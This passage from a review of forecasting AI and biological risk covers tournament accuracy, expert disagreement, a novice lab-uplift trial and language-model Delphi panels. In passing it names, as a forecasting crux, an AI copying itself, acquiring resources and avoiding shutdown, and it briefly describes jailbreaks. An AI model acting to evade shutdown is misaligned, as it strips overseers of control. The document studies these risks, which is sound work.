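| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are far from independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them together. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of only between about 2 and 4. If they were independent, the factor would be the product of the four ratios, about 65.

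By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

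Over all 38 questions, these differences largely cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the result as overall parity between superforecasters and experts. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

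The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a simple rule predicting no change, but it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the success of the simple rules to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change gives a near-perfect forecast in every year without a catastrophe and fails completely in the year one happens. Its good score on these questions is therefore a poor reason to use it to forecast extinction, though it does show how little the forecasters improved on it for ordinary questions.

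Participants' short-run accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, so short-run accuracy cannot yet settle the dispute between the two groups. The result is weaker evidence that skill and long-run views are unrelated, because 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely, which pushes the correlation towards zero.

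More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would favour the experts' view of how fast AI is progressing, but they could still be wrong about whether it leads to disaster.

### Why debate changed few minds

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

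The participants looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their estimates) that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

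Bayes' rule shows why the answer to a short-run question can change a sceptic's forecast so little. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic's odds would have to rise about 208-fold, which would take evidence 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Reaching even 1% would take evidence about eight times as likely. A very capable AI system could easily appear in both kinds of world, so its arrival would be much weaker evidence than that. The tournament participants who were most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes will give little evidence about which group is right.

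The participants spent weeks on each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with the other side doesn't explain the impasse. They seem to have disagreed about where the burden of proof lies, which can lead people who accept the same facts to very different probabilities. Someone who takes an outside view starts from the record of past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and wants strong evidence before expecting AI to be different. Someone who takes an inside view reasons from what AI systems might be able to do and considers the past a poor guide.

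It may also matter that forecasts about the distant future can't be proved wrong soon. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This could happen if they looked for evidence that supported their existing view and were more careful only when they could soon be proved wrong.

The groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the original gap may therefore come from disagreement about how soon disaster would happen, but the comparison can't show how much, because the broader question also covered more kinds of harm.

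In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) describes the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. Follow-up work has focused on finding better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works back through earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

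Karger and colleagues had proposed a measure for choosing among such events. For an early event A and a later catastrophe X, it is

$$\frac{\left|\text{mean}\,P(X\mid A)-\text{mean}\,P(X\mid \text{not }A)\right|}{\text{average standard deviation of the two sets of forecasts}}$$

They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a panel's average probability of catastrophe is 12% if A happens and 4% if it doesn't, and the standard deviations of its forecasts are 3 and 5 percentage points. The measure is the difference of 8 points divided by the average standard deviation of 4, or 2. For an irrelevant event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, it would be close to zero. A high value means that panelists expect the event to change their minds and reduce their disagreement. Whether it should change their minds depends on how well they understand the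 link between A and X.

### A Delphi panel of 272 experts

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk.

For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things that are hard to quantify, such as democracy or privacy. The main scenario, "business as usual", assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks.

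In that scenario, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. When the experts assumed that pragmatic safety measures were in place, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%.

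The two studies define a catastrophe very differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, though they look far more alarming. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. Their financial threshold of $100 billion is even easier to reach, since it equals $100,000 for each of those million deaths. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on one kind, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify.

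The 24 figures can't simply be combined either. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 89%. Probably few of the experts believe that. The categories overlap, so an attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If they overlapped completely, the overall probability would be the largest single figure, 21.5%. The study did not ask for an overall probability, so we can't tell from the answers where in this range it should be.

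The response scale may also have raised the numbers. An expert with no firm opinion might spread the probability evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The answers were not just an even spread, since that would give an average severity of 3 out of 5 and the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" 3.49. Still, having to divide 100% among only five levels may have discouraged answers as low as 1 in 10,000, even from experts who believed that was the chance.

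Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They chose 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The percentages are means, which a minority of high answers can pull upwards. The experts' individual answers are public, so other researchers can calculate the medians.

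The study is more useful for ranking risks, which is mainly what Saeri and colleagues designed it to do, because a panel that overstates every probability may still rank the risks sensibly. The experts also considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

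### Percentages, odds and tiny probabilities

For events with a chance well below 1%, the wording of the question can affect the answer more than the panel's knowledge does. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, some people were asked for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for odds in the form "1 in X". The answers in odds were about six orders of magnitude lower, a difference that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

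One commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested that answers differ by format because people usually see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

*1-in-X bias* reports five experiments that fit this explanation. In them, 975 adults judged the chance of catching a disease, and a risk written as "1 in 12" seemed larger to them than the same risk written as "3 in 36". This is compatible with the tournament's result, though it may look like the opposite, because if "1 in 1,000" feels like a big risk, a person who wants to express a tiny one will choose a much larger X. The experiments tested how people read a stated risk, not how they choose a number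 to express one, so they support only half of this explanation.

The tournament's survey also had a possible confound, because the odds version came with examples of very rare events. Those examples could have lowered the answers even without the change of format. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give examples to both the percentage group and the odds group, and vary whether the examples were mostly rare events or included common ones as well.

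It is unclear how much this affects specialists. Writing in a personal capacity, a member of the Institute's staff argued that experts had usually thought about the subject before, and that superforecasters were more fluent in probabilities than the public. The commenter accepted that the effect was probably smaller for them, but said that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. If using odds lowered experts' answers by only a factor of a thousand, the tournament's 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

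*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Institute's plans, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but treat them as much larger than they are when asked to think about them. Simply asking people about extinction may therefore raise their estimates of its probability.

Karger and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these problems. An analyst can break a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, so that nobody has to estimate a tiny probability directly. Forecasters could practise in simulated worlds to gain experience of events with a chance below 1%. Coherence checks can catch a forecaster who rates war as less likely in the next three years than in a particular one of those years.

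They also recommend the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, or the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%. Under the Brier score, both errors carry the same expected penalty, 0.00008. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.014 for understating the risk and 0.007 for overstating it. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, which later scores cannot offset. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a reason to take small probabilities seriously, but only if they expect someone to collect enough outcomes to score them.

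### Forecasts of AI task length in 2026

Forecasters learn about their errors much sooner on questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In April and May 2026 it asked them about time horizons on METR's software tests, this time meaning the length of tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours.

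| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this was already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, and above what the public expected.

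The experts' first forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months until December. They then expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes about 1.2 further doublings, so this implied a doubling every 29 to 39 months. The medians come from separate questions, so any individual expert may not have expected such a sharp slowdown, but the panel's answers don't fit a steady trend. The superforecasters' answers implied a milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

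One result in May doesn't establish how fast the trend is. The record doubled in 18 days because METR added a new model to its results, and it may then not change for months. The measurements are also becoming less reliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the error is in the same direction as in the tournament, where both groups underestimated AI progress.

Some of the panel's questions depend on the panelists' own future opinions. One asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts' median answer was 80%. This lets the organisers settle a vague question, but it can confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after a reader found an error in how it had presented one such question. Someone who expects a fifth of the panel to call AI progress rapid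 would predict a 20% share for "rapid", even if they were sure that progress would be moderate.

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel's participants estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, without any organised attempt at persuasion like the failed debates. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it will be harmful, so the two groups may still be as far apart on extinction as they were in 2022.

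## Forecasts of biological risk and a trial that tested them

An experiment can check some of the claims behind forecasts of catastrophe, even if the forecasts are about 2100 and can't be scored for decades. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic was and how much AI might raise that risk. It later asked a second panel to predict the result of a trial that measured whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

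### Asking for a probability under a supposition

The first study used conditional elicitation. An expert gives a baseline probability for an event, then a new probability on the supposition that a stated capability or safeguard exists. For an event X and a condition C, the answers should satisfy

$$P(X)=P(C)\,P(X\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(X\mid\text{not }C)$$

Someone who gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance overall, and a 1.5% chance if AI has a certain ability, can't consistently think the ability more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they think the ability is 10% likely, they have to put the risk without it at about 0.17%. An analyst can use this arithmetic to catch contradictions in one expert's answers. A panel's medians needn't fit it, since the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.

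A conditional probability also doesn't estimate cause and effect. An expert who supposes that AI will match the best virologists by early 2026 will probably suppose that AI has advanced quickly in other ways too. The probability reflects everything the expert expects to accompany the ability, so it may overstate the effect of the ability alone.

### The 2025 study

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity. The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

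The median expert's baseline estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute then described 13 things language models might be able to do and asked the experts for a new estimate assuming each one. According to its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Some of the other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% gives about 14%.

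The generalists' results were similar to the experts'. But *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than experts did.

Individual forecasters disagree far more than the two groups' similar results suggest. In the later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters answered a nearly identical question that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but the 25th percentile was 0.005% and the 75th was 1%, which is 200 times as high. Choosing one ordinary member of the panel over another can therefore change the estimate much more than the fivefold increase that the median expert attributed to AI.

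*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a threat model to reach estimates of a similar size, with a stated AI capability raising the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. This support is only partly independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run that survey.

### The estimated effect of safeguards

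The experts also estimated the risk if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%. They then supposed that two protections were also in place. AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

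With both protections, the median fell to 0.4%. The protections removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added to the baseline, or about nine tenths. The median also returned close to the baseline when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

These answers show that the experts consider the danger manageable, which helps a government decide where to focus. They are weaker evidence of how well the protections would work, because the experts had to guess how thoroughly companies would screen orders and how often attackers would get around a model's defences. No one has a record of outcomes to check those guesses against.

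### The capability arrived before the forecasts did

The Institute also asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. When the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested virologists for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top-performing team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another capability on the list.

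The pooled forecast was therefore at least five years too late on a question within the experts' own field. Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. The error matters for the risk estimate because the baseline of 0.3% came from people who mostly thought the dangerous capabilities were still years away.

Taken literally, the study's conditional answer then applied, and specialists should have moved towards 1.5%. The Institute surveyed the second panel after the result for o3 was public, and the panel's median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members and some in the second may not have known about o3. But it is a reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts predict what they will think once the condition is met.

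### A trial with 153 beginners

A high score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by Active Site, a research non-profit. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to build a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models' biological safety filters were off, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

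The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with such a low success rate would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

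The results favoured AI more on smaller measures of progress. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

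### What the forecasters predicted

Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The table gives their median answers.

| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% |
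| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The pooled median forecast was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the AI group. Chance could explain the first error. If the true success rate was 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. But if the AI group's true rate was 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

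Every group's median forecast was too high for both arms of the trial, so no weighted average of those medians could have removed the error. Giving all the weight to the superforecasters would have halved the error for the AI arm, and their forecasting records gave some reason to do so in advance. The pooled forecast was more accurate than the figures Hong and colleagues had used to plan the trial, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

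The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were the furthest off, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how much a beginner doesn't know. The panel was too small, though, to establish that one group was better than another. The difference between the superforecasters and the experts was not statistically significant for either success rate. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in just over 75% of the samples.

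The ranking also depends on which quantity one scores. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, the superforecasters' imply 2, and the whole panel's imply 2.25, though the ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind. Hong and colleagues' combined model estimates a multiplier of 1.32 for the core tasks, close to the virologists' 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial showed that the panel greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but it did not rule out the panel's implied estimate of how much AI multiplies their chances.

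### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

That fall is small enough that a change in who answered could have caused it. The main text of Parry and colleagues' post gives a first-round median of 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote seems to give 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% only for the 65 who returned. If the footnote is right, leaving out the other 12 changed the median as much as the trial did.

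Parry and colleagues report that the estimates also converged, with the middle half of the answers covering a much narrower range in the second survey. They attribute this to the forecasters having seen both the trial result and each other's predictions, but the design can't separate the two effects. The trial result is a good reason to agree, but seeing that most others gave a lower figure may be a poor one if those others had no better evidence. Showing half the panel only the trial result would have revealed how much of the convergence came from each.

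The forecasters came to agree closely on what a repeat of the trial would find. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, their median prediction for the AI group was 7%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that range is a difference of about one person. The result would vary much more than that by chance, so the forecasters agreed more closely than any single trial of this size could confirm. For 2030, they predicted 11%.

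Parry and colleagues also used conditional elicitation to ask how future results would affect the outbreak risk. If a repeat found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Before the trial's result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. A later finding of 25% would be close to that expectation, yet the forecasts imply that it would more than double the risk. The larger gap between the two groups in the hypothetical result may account for part of the rise. The 1.3% is also almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza, which is a much more dangerous ability than success at separate, simplified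 tasks with all the materials supplied. Either forecasters regard the trial's tasks as a very good proxy for making a virus, or they respond more to the word "half" than to the ability being described.

### Why the trial does not validate the epidemic estimate

The trial gave the forecasters a measured outcome, which catastrophic-risk panels almost never get. It exposed a large shared error within months and led many of them to revise their views. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), calls the advance forecasts a very useful reference point because they show that the result surprised most specialists. Without them, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it.

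But success in a laboratory is only one link between AI and an epidemic. In a simple model, the annual risk from deliberate attacks by beginners depends on

$$\text{people who try}\times P(\text{make a pathogen})\times P(\text{cause an epidemic}\mid\text{made})$$

when the total is small. The trial bears on the middle factor and provides no information about the other two. A forecaster could be wrong about the trial and still be right about the total, if an overestimate of beginners' skill happened to offset an underestimate of how many people would try. An accurate forecast of the trial would be equally compatible with a badly wrong total.

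The question about outbreaks also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which have little to do with beginners. If a forecaster attributed a tenth of the risk to beginners using AI, ruling out that risk would only lower a 0.3% estimate to 0.27%. This helps explain why almost half of the forecasters didn't change their estimates, even though the panel had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold.

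Forecasters' accuracy on the trial was also only loosely related to their estimates of epidemic risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ranked on 12 questions with known answers, had a median outbreak risk of 0.18% in the first survey and 0.10% in the second, but the middle half of their first estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argued for preferring superforecasters' lower estimates of biological catastrophe to experts' estimates, partly on the basis of track records it called scant. The trial is one more result in favour of the lower estimates, but it tested only predictions about students in a laboratory over eight weeks.

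Waiting until 2028 won't settle which estimate is right either, because a year without an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%.

### Newer models

The participants had four hours of training in using AI and did not always use the mid-2025 models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot a problem. The trial therefore measured what typical beginners got out of the models, which may be less than the models' latent ability. The METR post says nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate the effect of AI in the real world, and recommends repeating them about every six months.

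*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the forecasters may have learned the wrong lesson from the result. Many people took it as a sign that the main barrier was practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned one core task correctly, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

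Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If bad advice held the beginners back, better models could help them more than the forecasters' 7% for 2026 implies. This is a prediction about a future trial, and people would still have to do the practical work even with correct advice.

The contrast with computer-based work supports the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. For laboratory work, the review still relies on the trial of 153 people. No one appears to have published a repeat of that trial with 2026 models, so the 7% forecast remains untested.

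## Panels made of language models

Human panels are too slow to reconvene for every new AI model. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. Language models can answer the same questions in minutes, so researchers have begun to use them as panelists. The main doubt is whether five answers from one model count as more than one opinion.

### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models in place of both the experts and the organiser. The procedure has five steps:

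1. The analyst writes five personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. For cyberattacks these are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. A language model answers the question once as each persona. Every persona gets the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons, without access to the others' answers.
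3. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower figures, without naming the personas.
4. Each persona reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The analyst combines the final estimates, usually with a mean, or with a median if a few answers are very high.

Repeating the pilot study's five malware questions this way with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. At that price an analyst can change one piece of evidence or one phrase in the question and run the whole panel again. Unlike human experts, the new panel has no memory of its earlier answers.

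### Tests on known scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check, because nobody knows the true probability that a criminal group will succeed with AI. They used the success rates of AI agents on the hacking benchmarks BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, the last of which covers 1,507 flaws in open-source software. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and short descriptions of the agents. The personas answered only once and had no mediator, so these tests don't cover the full procedure.

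| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Mean error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Mean error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels were much more accurate than a simple average of the other agents' scores. The BountyBench correlations are high partly because that benchmark mixes three kinds of task, and agents repair flaws far more often than they detect them. Predicting from the kind of task alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

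Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only the numbers. The correlation within each kind of BountyBench task fell to 0.30, and the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell to −0.22 and −0.40. A panel that guesses near the average would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.

Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while restoring the benchmark descriptions barely helped, so the panels were relying mainly on what the models had learned about other AI systems. One persona, for example, placed GPT-4o below two Claude models and above o3-mini. Recall of published results doesn't explain the accuracy, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 18.9 and 13.4 points when asked for the Cybench scores without any other results to compare.

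The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. Entering them into a risk model as 90% ranges would make the result look too certain.

### Comparison with human panels

On the pilot's malware questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the human Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6. The panel's closeness to Group A is little evidence that Group A was right, because the pilot did not settle which group was. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave even higher figures, which differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 points.

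In the ransomware study, the model panels' probability estimates were close to the human medians, but some of their quantity estimates were not. The table shows the median final estimates for the most capable AI system. The last row is the product of the medians, so it is only a rough total.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
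| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The written reasons don't explain why the Claude Opus 4.1 total is about 19 times the GPT-5.1 total. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but differed on how much those limits would restrict it.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both model panels had medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two panels differed by a factor of 2.6. The models may have seen the 2019 results in training, which should have made those results easier to match.

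The GPT-5.1 panel lowered its estimates by 11% to 28% in response to newer observations, which showed that each ice sheet had recently added only 0.1 to 0.2 mm more than its earlier trend implied. The estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the panel responded by the right amount.

### The ransom question

One large gap in the ransomware comparison came from an ambiguous question. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average loss of $550,000 among victims who pay. Experts had to estimate the average ransom over all successful attacks, but the risk model required the average among victims who pay, because it already included the payment rate as a separate factor.

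The human experts started from $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five personas multiplied that figure by the payment rate and started from about $165,000. Using the lower figure would count the payment rate twice and make the expected ransom 70% too low.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the panels' written reasons and reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared only in the traces, so reading the written reasons alone would not have revealed it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

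Discussion, which is meant to catch misreadings, spread one here. Only one Claude Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as intended, and it first answered $575,000. After the mediator reported a panel mean of $254,000 and one unusually high estimate, the persona cut its answer to $275,000 because its estimate was an outlier. Comparison with the human figures revealed the problem. Without them, an analyst would have seen four personas agreeing and a fifth moving towards their estimate.

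### Simulated experts in the ransomware study

Murray and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the ransomware study itself, with five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single round of estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their quantities were up to 70% lower. (The ransom misreading alone would produce a shortfall of that size, though Murray and colleagues don't report whether it occurred.)

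These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies the quantities. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues conclude that simulated panels may systematically underestimate risk. However, the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's estimate of the number of criminal groups was almost six times the human experts', so no single correction would work for every model.

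Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the total. In the earlier example of the PERT distribution, the damage from an attack had a most likely value of $300,000 but a mean of about $633,000, because the maximum was $2.5 million. If that is the damage without AI, a simulated expert might raise the most likely value to $330,000 but give a range of only $200,000 to $600,000. The mean would then be

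$$\frac{200{,}000+4\times330{,}000+600{,}000}{6}\approx 353{,}000$$

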